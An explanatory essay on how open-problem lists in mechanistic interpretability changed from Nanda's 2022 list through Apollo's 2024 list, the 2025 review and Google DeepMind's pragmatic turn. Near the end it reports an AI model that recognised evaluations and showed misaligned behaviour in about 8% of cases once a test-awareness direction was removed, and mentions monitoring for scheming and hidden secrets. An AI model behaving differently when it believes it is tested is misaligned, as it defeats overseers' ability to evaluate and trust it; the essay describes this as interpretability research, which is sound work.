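Most of these problems have a right answer known in advance (the sum, the maximum, the next day or the acronym), so the researcher only has to explain how the model gets there. The two superposition problems have no such answer, but the researcher chooses the features and can see which ones the model kept. In Sokoban, the researchers could check a supposed plan against the moves that followed.

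The models were also small, at least at first. Students found a successor head in GPT-2 Small before such heads were found in a model with 12 billion parameters. The work on addition started with one layer and moved on to three, while the proofs about the maximum covered only one-layer models.

The projects that made the most progress also had experienced people on them. Conmy supervised the work on sequences, Barez joined Quirke on addition, and FAR.AI staff did much of the work on Sokoban. Jain had no named supervisor, and the result was correspondingly modest, with some clear observations and an anomaly that nobody followed up.

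All of this comes from projects that succeeded, and the same features may be just as common among those that didn't. Problem 3.11 is a useful check. It involves training one model on several arithmetic tasks that researchers already understand, to see whether it learns the same circuits as models trained on each task alone. The tasks have known answers and the models are small. In November 2023 someone signed up to do this with five-digit addition and subtraction, and invited others to join. Another person signed up in January 2024. Neither the spreadsheet nor the Coda copy shows a result from either.

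The problem was tractable. Quirke, Neo and Barez trained models on the same pair of operations and found that individual nodes served both, whether a model started from a trained addition model or from scratch. They already had a finished analysis of addition and working tools, and two of them had published on the subject together. The people who signed up may have lacked these advantages or had less time, or they may have finished without reporting it.

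Even so, the comparison suggests that a known answer and a small model make a problem possible for a beginner but don't make the beginner likely to finish it. Problem 3.2, on sorting lists of varying length, is consistent with this. It is an A problem, listed right next to the sorting problem with the linked repository, but its row contains nothing but one person's contact details.

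## How the 2022 list aged, and Apollo's list of 2024

When Jain signed up for problem 4.4 in September 2024, Nanda had already stopped recommending the 2022 list as a source of problems. During 2023 and 2024, many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find a model's features, and none of the problems on the list uses one.

### The method the list missed

Nanda had come close to the idea of an SAE. In his post on superposition, he asked whether researchers could identify all the directions that correspond to features, which is what an SAE tries to do. Problem 9.59, in his post on learned features, is to reduce a layer's neuron activations to a smaller set of directions and see how interpretable they are. He was particularly interested in non-negative matrix factorisation, an older statistical method, because it tends to give sparse results. But a layer with superposition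 represents more features than it has neurons, so a smaller set of directions can't include a separate one for each feature. An SAE's dictionary can, because it can have many more directions than the layer has neurons.

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues published their work on SAEs, and Anthropic used an SAE to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* says the difficulty of interpreting single neurons had been a "serious roadblock" until then. It also compares the number of features learned to a knob, since learning more features gives a finer description of the model.

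Problem 1.1, on reverse engineering one neuron in a one-layer model, shows how the method changed the questions. If the layer is in superposition, the activation of neuron $n$ is roughly

$$x_n \approx \sum_i c_i f_{i,n}$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $f_{i,n}$ is how far its direction points along that neuron. Suppose that two unrelated features have values of 0.6 and 0.5 for $f_{i,n}$. An activation of 1.2 could then mean that one feature is present with strength 2, that the other is present with strength 2.4, or that both are present more weakly. The neuron alone can't distinguish these cases, but the whole layer can, because the two features affect other neurons differently.

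A researcher with an SAE would therefore study a feature instead, looking for the texts that activate it and its effect on the output. The one-layer model is still convenient for this because one unit of feature $i$ changes the logits by about $W_U W_{\text{out}} \mathbf{f}_i$, where $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the neurons' activity into the residual stream and $W_U$ maps the residual stream to logits.

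A project on SAEs can still involve neurons. *How Polysemantic Can One Neuron Be?* was a newcomer's attempt to get some practice with SAEs without looking through thousands of features. It takes one neuron and examines how many features align more closely with it than with any other neuron, and whether those features have anything in common. With 4,000 features and 512 neurons, the average would be about eight features per neuron.

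SAEs didn't make neurons obsolete, however. Researchers later found circuits of neurons that were as sparse and as faithful to the model as circuits of SAE features. They used the neurons' own activations instead of the layer's output, along with a better method of scoring importance. In an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda explained why he thought SAEs were overrated. A newcomer in 2024 still needed to know about SAEs, which the 2022 list couldn't teach, but the list's questions about neurons were not necessarily bad.

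### How the notice came about

Apollo Research published its own list on 18 July 2024. In the introduction, Apollo praised Nanda's list but noted that it was over a year and a half old and that many of its ideas no longer reflected what some researchers saw as the frontier. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, *A List of 45 Mech Interp Project Ideas from Apollo Research*, Nanda agreed that his list was "SO out of date" and said he took no offence.

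Another commenter suggested that Nanda put a short notice at the top of each of his posts, linking to Apollo's list or whatever he now recommended. The notice would be modeled on the banner that marks old Python design documents as historical. Nanda thought this was reasonable. He had been putting off writing an updated version, and there was nothing else he felt confident enough to recommend. He hadn't yet read Apollo's list closely.

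His notice is dated 19 July, the day after Apollo's list came out. In it, he says he no longer recommends the sequence "as a reliable source of problems worth working on", gives the absence of SAEs as an example, and hopes to have time one day for a second version. He doesn't link to a replacement.

The notice is in the introduction. The superposition post has a separate, undated note saying that work on SAEs "substantially changes the landscape of what problems matter here". The post on toy language models seems to have no warning, so a newcomer who follows a direct link to it could easily miss that the list is out of date.

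### A team's leftover ideas

Sharkey explained in *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas* (2024) that Apollo's interpretability team had finished a few projects and generated more ideas for what to do next than it had time to work on. The team published these ideas for others to use.

Apollo's list has seven categories: sparse dictionary learning (which includes SAEs), applied interpretability, models designed to be interpretable, other ways of understanding features, theoretical foundations, meta-research and philosophy, and engineering. About half the ideas are in sparse dictionary learning. Several of these are about transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but are trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a layer's activations. If the field moved on from these methods, much of the list would age as Nanda's did.

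Each idea is labelled with the first name of whoever proposed it, so readers can see whose judgement it reflects and whom to contact. Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq proposed most of the ideas, and Dan Braun, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill ("Nix") and Stefan Heimersheim proposed the rest. Usually more than one team member supported an idea, but not everyone considered every idea a high priority.

The ideas are unevenly scoped, as the team acknowledged. One is a single line about applying sparse dictionary learning to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Another, on image models, describes an SAE in detail, including the shapes of its weight matrices. The philosophical ideas include the question "What is a feature?"

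Apollo's list had no difficulty grades, time estimates, or common starter code, so beginners had to work out for themselves whether an idea would take a weekend or a year. Some entries did suggest a model or link to earlier work. Goldowsky-Dill, for example, recommended training transcoders on GPT-2 or a smaller model, such as one of Nanda's four-layer toy models.

### Do SAEs learn pairs of opposite directions?

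This idea, from Braun, follows from the way an SAE works. Its coefficients can't be negative, so each dictionary direction can be added to the total but never subtracted. Some properties may run both ways along a single line, however. For example, a model might represent sentiment as $a\mathbf{v}$, with $a$ positive for praise and negative for criticism. An SAE could copy this with two dictionary directions, $\mathbf{v}$ and $-\mathbf{v}$:

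$$a\mathbf{v} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)\,\mathbf{v} + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)\,(-\mathbf{v})$$

At most one of the two terms is active at a time. A researcher counting dictionary directions would therefore count one property as two features, and might label them separately without noticing the connection.

The Apollo team had seen SAEs learn such pairs on artificial data, a dense cloud of random points, when the team used one kind of sparsity penalty. Braun wanted to know whether this also happens in language models. To test this, one computes the cosine similarity of every pair of directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A beginner could run this test on a public SAE in an afternoon, and a difficulty grade would have made that clear.

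A commenter, apparently Leo Gao of OpenAI (another commenter calls them Leo), had already done this for a 256,000-feature SAE trained on GPT-4. Only 286 features (about 0.1%) had a partner with a similarity below −0.9, and 1,314 (about 0.5%) had one below −0.7.

Such pairs are rare but unlikely to be accidents. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so random pairs would almost never reach −0.9, even among billions. The count doesn't show whether each pair represents one property, which would require reading the texts that activate each half. It may also miss two-way properties that an SAE represents differently. For instance, an SAE that learns a constant offset could start from $-\mathbf{v}$ and add varying amounts of $\mathbf{v}$, though that direction would then be active nearly all the time.

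### Could hand-written rules replace a tiny language model?

Bushnaq proposes taking a small model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of millions of short synthetic children's stories, and writing Python code for every rule a researcher can find in its weights. The researcher would then compare the code's performance with the model's.

Many of the rules would be n-grams, which predict a token from the few tokens before it. For example, the code would give "time" a high probability after "Once upon a". Another rule would continue repeated sequences, as an induction head does. The finished program would assign a probability to every possible next token, as the model does, so a researcher could compare the two by their loss on new stories.

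Bushnaq didn't specify a score, but a natural one is the share of the model's improvement over some simple baseline that the rules recover:

$$\frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{rules}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

If guessing from word frequencies alone gave a loss of 6, the rules gave 3 and the model gave 2, the rules would recover three quarters of the model's improvement over guessing. The remaining quarter would measure what researchers don't understand.

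The rules have to come from the weights, because a program could match the model's performance by a different method. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen instead built n-gram rules from the training data and looked for the ones whose predictions best matched a transformer's, mainly on TinyStories. This describes the model's predictions in simple terms, but it doesn't explain how the model selects a rule, which Bushnaq's project would have to explain.

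How much such a project would teach about larger models is debatable. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, his series of short LessWrong posts, Heimersheim worried that TinyStories models merely implement n-grams of two or three tokens, in which case fully understanding one would reveal little. A commenter replied that GPT-4 might also be a bunch of heuristics. Heimersheim apparently changed his mind after spending a morning generating stories with the models, whose language was better than he had expected. Apollo's list includes a similar idea under his name, which is to understand a small model from first layer to last.

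### Answers in the comments

Leo also answered other questions from Braun, including how much it helps to start training with the SAE's encoder (the part that computes the coefficients) as the transpose of its decoder (the dictionary). Leo replied that it helps "tremendously", because it leaves far fewer dictionary directions that are never active, and pointed to a plot in the appendix of a paper he had co-written. The person who replied, probably Braun, had missed the plot.

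A third question was whether it matters if the training data is shuffled, so that each batch mixes tokens from many texts. Leo had only preliminary experiments and intuition to go on. He was confident that an SAE trained on unshuffled data would end up the same with the right settings, but guessed that it would train much less efficiently. Neighbouring tokens share information, so a batch of 131,072 tokens in blocks of 64 contains less variety than its size suggests. The other commenter doubted that the loss of efficiency would be large. Leo put his confidence at 80%, and the two ended with a better question, which was how similar a model's activations are within one text compared with across texts.

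Sharkey had proposed applying SAEs to a small image model. A commenter had recently trained SAEs on every layer of one such model, InceptionV1, and written a paper on some of the results. To study feature splitting, in which a larger SAE breaks one feature into several more specific ones, another commenter recommended the maximum-of-$K$ model from the work on compact proofs. They expected a student they were mentoring to test this within a month or two.

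These replies show a risk of working from a published list. A newcomer could have spent weeks on a question that someone at a large laboratory had already answered. Searching the literature wouldn't have turned up the GPT-4 count, which became public because Apollo published the question. For questions like this one, posting a list is an easy way to find out what other researchers know, and a newcomer would do well to read the comments or ask the proposer before starting.

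Later readers also need to see the answers. Apollo's list has no equivalent of Bailey's tracking spreadsheet, and the copy with Leo's answers underneath still lists the question about opposite directions as open.

At least one idea on Apollo's list led to a finished project. Braun, crediting Noa Nabeshima, had suggested making a better version of TinyStories, which he called formulaic and small. He said help with computing costs might be available. In May 2025, Finke announced the result in *SimpleStories* and cited the request in Apollo's list. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation* (2025) describes two million stories each in English and Japanese, and reports that models trained on them learn from less data and are easier to interpret than those trained on TinyStories.

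This is better evidence of uptake than most entries in Bailey's spreadsheet, but the idea didn't spread far. Braun and Nabeshima both co-wrote *Introducing SimpleStories* with Finke, Rodriguez and colleagues. Its page is dated March 2024, four months before Apollo's list, although this may be a mistake for 2025. If the date is right, the project began before the list appeared.

### Heimersheim's lists by size

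Heimersheim also published his own lists, divided into short, medium-sized and larger projects. These divisions give newcomers some of the guidance that Apollo's list lacks, but not the time estimates that Nanda attached to his letters.

One short project is to write a few prompts that contain several concepts to different degrees and use them to test whether the model represents concepts as directions. The medium-sized projects include follow-ups to Heimersheim's own work on layer normalisation. This step rescales the residual stream before it enters each layer, which complicates the analysis of circuits. Heimersheim had removed it from GPT-2 Small by gradually retraining the model, with little loss of performance, and released the code and the model. A newcomer could look for prompts on which the altered model does worse, or try the method on a model with about two billion parameters.

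One of the larger projects Heimersheim proposed concerns what he calls activation plateaus. When a researcher gradually changes a model's internal activity, the output often stays nearly the same and then changes sharply, as if the model had a limited number of output states. Heimersheim suggested restricting the input to one narrow kind of sentence, which might leave fewer than 1,000 states, and trying to list them. He found the plateaus hard to reconcile with other evidence that models represent features as directions, and thought a theory was missing. He later linked to fuller descriptions of some projects in a document for people he might mentor.

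## The 2025 review: open problems for a whole field

In January 2025, six months after publishing its team's leftover ideas, Apollo Research brought out a much longer account of unsolved problems across the whole field, "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" by Sharkey and colleagues (the 2025 review). The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research published it in September. Its 29 authors came from 18 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and EleutherAI. Nanda was one of them, as were four of the five people named on Apollo's list.

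Apollo combined the authors' views on behalf of the philanthropic research funder Schmidt Sciences, and warned that the result may not match any one author's opinion. Nanda wrote the 2022 list for newcomers choosing a first project, whereas Sharkey and colleagues wrote about which problems the field would gain most from prioritising, which is more useful to someone who runs a team or gives out grants.

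### Three parts, and three steps of reverse engineering

The first part of the review covers methods and their theoretical foundations. The second covers applications: monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning, controlling them, predicting what they will do, improving how they are built, and extracting knowledge from them. The third is about social and technical questions, such as how findings could support AI policy.

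Sharkey and colleagues give a demanding definition of understanding a network: being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. They cite the proofs about a one-layer model that finds the maximum of a list as an early glimpse of what formal guarantees might look like, and add that researchers obtained them "with great difficulty".

The 2025 review divides reverse engineering into three steps. The researcher breaks the network into parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does, and tests the hypothesis. If the hypothesis fails, the researcher either described a part wrongly or chose the wrong parts, and starts again. In the IOI work, for example, the parts were attention heads, one hypothesis was "this head turns attention away from the repeated name", and the tests included removing everything outside the circuit.

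The review also covers the opposite approach, which starts with a human concept and looks for it in the network, usually with a probe. This only finds concepts that somebody thought to look for.

### Breaking a network into parts

Sparse dictionary methods, which include SAEs and transcoders, were the most popular way to do the first step when the review appeared. Sharkey and colleagues list eight limitations, starting with errors in the copies. Researchers measure these errors by replacing a running model's activations with an SAE's copy and checking how much worse the model predicts text. With a 16-million-direction SAE, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its computation. In GPT-2 Small, performance fell by 10% with SAEs trained on task-specific data and by 40% with SAEs trained on general text.

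A larger dictionary reduces the error, but a large enough one would have a separate direction for every piece of training data, which would explain nothing. Feature splitting is a mild form of this problem. The most basic objection is that SAEs describe activations, while the weights do the computing, so an SAE can show that a feature is present without showing how the model computed it.

Sharkey and colleagues called for very different approaches. One was to decompose the weights, which Braun and others had just begun to do. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the early versions of this method. The first split a network into components that add up to the original, and selected a few for each input. Every component was as large as the network, so this took a lot of memory. The next version used much simpler components and trained a second network to estimate which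 ones each input needs.

The largest published step came in April 2026, when Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads the activations along one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes its result along another, $\mathbf{u}_c$. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

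For every token, the second network gives each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then deliberately damages the model. Leaving aside a small correction for whatever the sum misses, it replaces $W$ with

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

and penalises any change in the model's output. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay on. One with an importance of 0 can be off, on or anywhere in between, and the output should stay the same regardless. A further penalty keeps the importances low, so that each token needs few subcomponents. Some of the values of $m_c$ are random, and others come from a search for the combination that does the most harm.

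Allowing unimportant parts to be on as well as off discourages feature splitting. Suppose a model uses one mechanism for both recipes and contracts, but the decomposition contains two copies of it, one marked as important only for recipes and the other only for contracts. If training always switched off the unimportant copy, the output would be right and the mistake would go undetected. With both copies on, the mechanism's output is twice as large as it should be, and the penalty applies.

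This seems to work. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, and it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them. In the transcoders they tested, the number of directions used grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The main decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents in total and an average of 205 per token.

Weight decomposition also handles attention behavior spread across several heads, which SAEs handle badly. In one layer, a subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while removing others from the same matrix barely changed it.

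The copies are still poor, however. The original model's loss is 2.71. With every subcomponent on, the loss is 2.72, which the original model reached after 82% of its training. With only the subcomponents that the method marks as having any importance, the loss is 2.94, which the original reached after 12%. The 12% figure matters more, because the method is meant to explain each output with a few parts. It is close to the 10% for GPT-4, although that SAE replaced one layer of a much larger model and this method replaced the attention and MLP weights in every layer of a small one. Loss falls more and more slowly during training, so neither figure means that most of the model's ability is gone.

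The method also fails under a determined attack. Searching for harmful settings of the supposedly unimportant parts produced a KL divergence (a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved) of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but nobody has established how much is enough. They also found that their method was more accurate than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but that this advantage disappeared when they trained both for the same objective.

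A method that the review mentioned as a possibility now works on a complete language model, though one smaller than GPT-2 Small. People who wrote the review, including Sharkey and Bushnaq, did much of this work. Those two were already developing the approach when the review came out, and had both moved to the company Goodfire by the time they co-wrote the 2026 paper.

### Checking an explanation

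Sharkey and colleagues write that treating hypotheses as conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace" in the field, and circuits are one of their main examples. A circuit can match the model well on average but badly on individual prompts. If it reproduces 50% of the model's preference for the right answer on one prompt and 150% on another, the average is 100%. The score also depends on how the researcher disables the rest of the model. Sharkey and colleagues also write that researchers have mostly chosen tasks that looked easy to explain. They call this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about searching for lost keys where the light is best. Many of the circuit problems on the 2022 list were deliberately easy in this sense.

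One remedy they propose is benchmarks that compare methods on the same tasks. *MIB* (2025), by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, appeared three months after the review was posted. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores a particular variable. The models range from GPT-2 Small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The second track also includes questions about cities.

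In the circuit track, the score starts from

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to an altered prompt, $N$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else disabled, and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything disabled. A circuit that behaves just like the model has an $f$ of 1. Entrants submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, so they can't pick the one size that happens to look good.

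There are two ways to combine the nine results. One measures how far $f$ is from 1 and suits a researcher who wants to explain the model as it is. The other rewards a high $f$, even above 1. Leaving out IOI's negative name movers, which push against the right answer, would tend to improve a circuit's score on the second measure and worsen it on the first.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. The table shows some results on the first measure, where 0 is best.

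| Task and model | Random circuit | Best existing method | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Easier science questions, Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | No entry |

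There is almost no room for improvement on IOI by this measure, and the entries improved more on the other measure. But an entry in this track is only a file that lists which parts matter. It doesn't have to describe what any of them do, so someone can get a near-perfect score while understanding very little about the circuit. The scores also summarise whole test sets, so they don't answer the objection about individual prompts.

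The second track comes closer to testing a description. Suppose a researcher claims to have found where a model stores a city's continent. They run the model on a prompt about Paris, replace that part of its activity with the value from a prompt about Tokyo, and check whether the model now puts Paris in Asia. The score is the share of swaps that change the answer as predicted.

One existing method learns which coordinates of an activation vector to swap. In all 12 comparisons that Arad and colleagues report, it did worse when the coordinates were SAE features than when they were the vector's plain dimensions, though sometimes by only a point. The competition's entrants beat the strongest existing method on Llama, raising the average score from 75% to 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries.

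Those gains came from adding nonlinear functions to the search. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible search can find almost any variable, including one that the search has learned itself and the model doesn't have. They call for more controls, so the new shared test still needs validating.

Only three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the other track, and together they submitted ten methods. Arad and Belinkov, who helped run the competition, also co-wrote one of the circuit entries.

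### Beating a simpler method

The strictest test in the review is whether interpretability can achieve a practical goal better than the alternatives. A detector that uses SAE features to catch 90% of harmful requests is less useful if a simple probe catches 95%. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that such comparisons were uncommon, and that interpretability tools had "not proven to be consistently useful" in them. For example, methods that edit a model's activations to remove dangerous knowledge had not been competitive.

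Steering has had the most eventful history since then. To steer a model, a researcher adds a vector to its activations as it runs, for example to make it more polite or to make it talk about bridges. An SAE provides many labelled directions to add. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025), a case study of SAEs as probing tools, cites a then-new result that they were not competitive for steering. It also names two uses for which they seemed to be the best available method: interpreting preference models, which score a language model's answers, and preventing unwanted behaviour in a model's output.

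*Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) partly reversed the finding about steering. With the features labelled differently, SAEs performed about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that was a baseline in the earlier comparison. The dictionary had contained useful directions, but researchers had picked the wrong ones because they relied on the labels. A likely reason is that a label can correctly describe the texts that activate a direction without predicting what the direction does to the output. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish descriptions of what activates a direction from descriptions of its effects, and recommend having both.

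Matching fine-tuning is still a modest result. Sharkey and colleagues doubted that interpretability should compete on steering, because most of machine learning already works on changing what models do. They expected it to have a better chance in auditing models for unsafe reasoning, monitoring them in use and working out why they misbehave.

For monitoring, the simple method may be the best one to pursue. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called a boring technique that works. A linear probe uses a model's internals, so it counts as interpretability in the review's broad sense, but using one doesn't require understanding how the model computes anything. If probes are good enough for monitoring, the case for full reverse engineering depends on tasks that probes can't do.

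### One question in both documents

The 2022 list and the review both raise the possibility that attention heads are in superposition, with one head doing several jobs or one job spread over several heads. This is problem 4.15 in Nanda's post on superposition.

| | The 2022 list | The 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can you build a toy model whose attention heads do different things on different inputs, and how does it handle the interference? | How can researchers decompose representations that are spread across attention heads? |
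| Model | A toy model the newcomer trains | None suggested |
| First step | Train it on many rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, predict A" | None; two earlier attempts cited |
| Difficulty | C–D, with a star | No grade |

Nanda's version describes an experiment. A newcomer could write down a few hundred such rules, train a one-layer model with fewer heads than rules, and see which heads implement which rules. The result from this toy model might not hold in real ones.

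The review covers the question in a few sentences, in its list of reasons why SAEs fall short. Sharkey and colleagues explain that an answer would matter because a method that can't deal with attention can't explain a transformer, but they don't describe an experiment that would answer the question. One of the attempts they cite has a first author named Mathwin, apparently the Chris Mathwin who looked for the pronoun circuit at the January 2023 hackathon.

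The subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens in several heads partly answer the review's question. They don't settle Nanda's question, because a job spread over several heads is not necessarily superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues use that term only for a layer that does more jobs than it has heads.

### What a beginner would have to add

The review has no difficulty grades, starter models or notebooks. Sharkey and colleagues do write that a good model to study would be open, cheap to run, similar to a broad range of other systems, trained on public data, and available in several copies trained from different random starts. But they say researchers haven't agreed on one, and the usual choices, such as GPT-2, meet only some of these criteria.

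A beginner would therefore have to choose a model and a task, reduce the problem to something they could finish, find code, pick an existing method to compare against, and decide in advance what result would count as success. Nanda partly made these decisions for the reader through his suggestions and grades. They are hard for someone new to research, who has little basis for judging which part of "improve the theoretical foundations of decomposition" might take a month.

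Later work supplies some of what is missing. For the problem of unfaithful circuits, the benchmark provides 10,000 training examples of IOI, a definition of success and a table of scores to beat. In one of the competition's entries, the entrants noticed that the estimated importance of a connection between two parts of a model can be positive on some samples of the data and negative on others. They recalculated the estimates on many random resamples and dropped the connections whose sign kept changing. A beginner could test a similarly small change in GPT-2 Small and use the benchmark's score to see whether it helped, though a task with more room for improvement than IOI would be a better choice.

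Bushnaq and colleagues likewise released their code, with advice on choosing the training settings. A newcomer could study the decomposition of their model, for instance by picking a subcomponent and predicting what removing it will change. Decomposing a new model is more work, since it involves balancing five training penalties against one another.

### Evidence of use

There is no clear public evidence that any funder has based a call for proposals on the review, including Schmidt Sciences, which sponsored it and also funds research.

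The evidence from papers is thin too. *MIB* closely fits the review's request for benchmarks but cites the review only in passing, and a benchmark of that size must have been well under way by January 2025. Bushnaq and colleagues refer readers to a review, apparently this one, for the faults of methods like SAEs. They use it as a convenient statement of why their work is needed, which isn't evidence that it gave them the idea.

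Nobody seems to have counted how many of the review's problems researchers have solved. The review has no equivalent of Bailey's spreadsheet, and its problems aren't numbered. Many appear as a sentence or two within a discussion of something else, so two people counting them would probably get different totals. None of the three problems above is solved, but each has a better method or a better test than it had in January 2025. In each case, the new work has also raised a further question about how good a solution needs to be.

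## From numbered problems to mentored research directions, 2025 and 2026

Nanda published a set of research directions in February 2025, seven months after he stopped recommending the 2022 list. He had written them for people applying to work with him at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with a mentor for several months, and he thought they might interest others too.

The directions cover six areas: models that reason at length before answering, SAEs, how fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower task) changes a model, behaviour that matters for safety, practical uses of interpretability, and the field's basic assumptions. They have no numbers, grades or time estimates. Some are nearly experiments, such as keeping the first few lines of a model's reasoning, regenerating the rest and checking whether the answer changes. Others are very open, like Nanda's question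 of whether circuits are real, which he admitted he had no clue how to research.

### A month of basics, then many small projects

In September 2025, Nanda updated his guide for newcomers. It has three stages:

- Spend at most a month (about 200 working hours) on the basics. These include coding a small transformer, patching activations, training probes and using an SAE.
- Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each.
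- Move on to sprints of one to two weeks. After each one, drop the project unless it is going very well.

Someone who spends four weeks on the second stage gets through at least four projects. Four weeks was roughly the time for a single B problem on the 2022 list.

Nanda tells beginners not to look for the best project, because they can't yet recognise it. He suggests that they "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor. One of his starter projects is to repeat, on a newer model, an experiment that found a single direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. This is fairly easy because the newcomer can reuse the data. Applying the method to a concept other than refusal is harder. In another project, the newcomer tries as many methods as possible to find a secret word that a researcher has trained models to hide. This project has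 a known right answer, like the most tractable problems on the 2022 list.

In the guide, Nanda still refers readers to lists, including a newer set of open problems he co-wrote about attribution graphs (diagrams of how a model's features influence one another and the output). He also recommends the 2025 review as a survey of the literature, but warns readers not to defer to it too much. Applicants to his MATS stream that summer also got a long list of suggested problems. But he expects people to outgrow such help. In the third stage, they write down at least 20 ideas of their own, score them, and compare their scores with a mentor's if they have one.

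### Why the advice changed

Methods in this field go out of date quickly. Nanda's guide names several past fads, including two that supplied many of the problems on the 2022 list. He no longer recommends interpreting toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, because researchers already know that such models are sometimes interpretable and he doubts that more detailed findings will carry over to real ones. Finding a circuit by patching is also no longer enough for a new contribution, unless the circuit reveals something deeper about the model. He thought small refinements to SAEs were at the tail end of a fad as well. In July 2024, he had used the absence of SAEs as his example of why the 2022 list was out of date, and only 14 months later he was advising newcomers to be wary of the method.

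He doesn't apply this warning to the first throwaway projects, where the aim is to learn. By that standard, working out how a small transformer picks the larger of two numbers is still reasonable practice, even if it is no longer worthwhile research.

Choosing a problem is also a skill, and Nanda considers it the slowest to learn. A beginner finds out within minutes or hours whether their code works, but it can take months to find out whether a research idea was good. With a published list, newcomers don't have to choose a problem themselves, which helps at the start but gives them no practice in choosing. A mentor can explain why one idea is better than another and tell them when to give up on an idea.

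Mentors are scarce, however. In Nanda's August 2025 round, each applicant spent 12 to 20 hours on a problem of their choice. He planned to take about 32 of them into a five-week online phase and about eight into a 12-week research phase. In the research phase, each pair would meet him for an hour and a half a week. He reported that almost everyone in his recent cohorts had published a paper at a leading conference as first or joint first author, and that five of the eight people in the latest cohort had started with little experience of the field.

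That is a far better record than the tracking spreadsheet shows for the 2022 list. But Nanda picked these people after seeing them do research, and they worked full-time with a stipend, so the comparison doesn't show how much the mentoring contributed. A list can also reach any number of readers without extra work, whereas each new pair takes more of a mentor's time. For people who don't get a place, the guide suggests writing to papers' first authors, who have more time than famous researchers.

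MATS's page for Arthur Conmy's stream in the Winter 2027 round also says that mentors will discuss project ideas with applicants. Conmy finds it easier to steer someone's project than to teach them to work fast. In the same round, MATS gave applicants for empirical research standardised tests of technical skill and "research taste", meaning judgement about what is worth doing, so applicants need some of this judgement before they have a mentor.

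### Pragmatic interpretability

By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Nanda had stopped hoping that the field would fully reverse engineer AI models. At the start of December, the interpretability team he runs at Google DeepMind announced the same change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper recommends starting from a safety goal and choosing a "proxy task", a task on today's models that measures progress toward that goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, often measuring progress by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations, without knowing how much a given improvement mattered. It learned more by testing whether detectors built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, as predicted, and found that they mostly did not.

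In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda (2025) used an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction, they saw misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. SAEs did no better than this method.

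This approach makes many of the listed problems less appealing. Google DeepMind's team doesn't consider toy models or GPT-2 Small good places to explore, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that larger models don't share. The team still thinks great projects are possible with these small models, but wants a stronger justification for such projects. The first four categories of the 2022 list, which contain 139 of the 339 entries in the Coda copy, rely heavily on such models.

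The team favours problems with few counterparts on the 2022 list, such as extracting a secret from a model, building monitors for dangerous behaviour that take little compute, and working out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes Nanda's stream in similar terms, so applicants now see these priorities before they choose a project.

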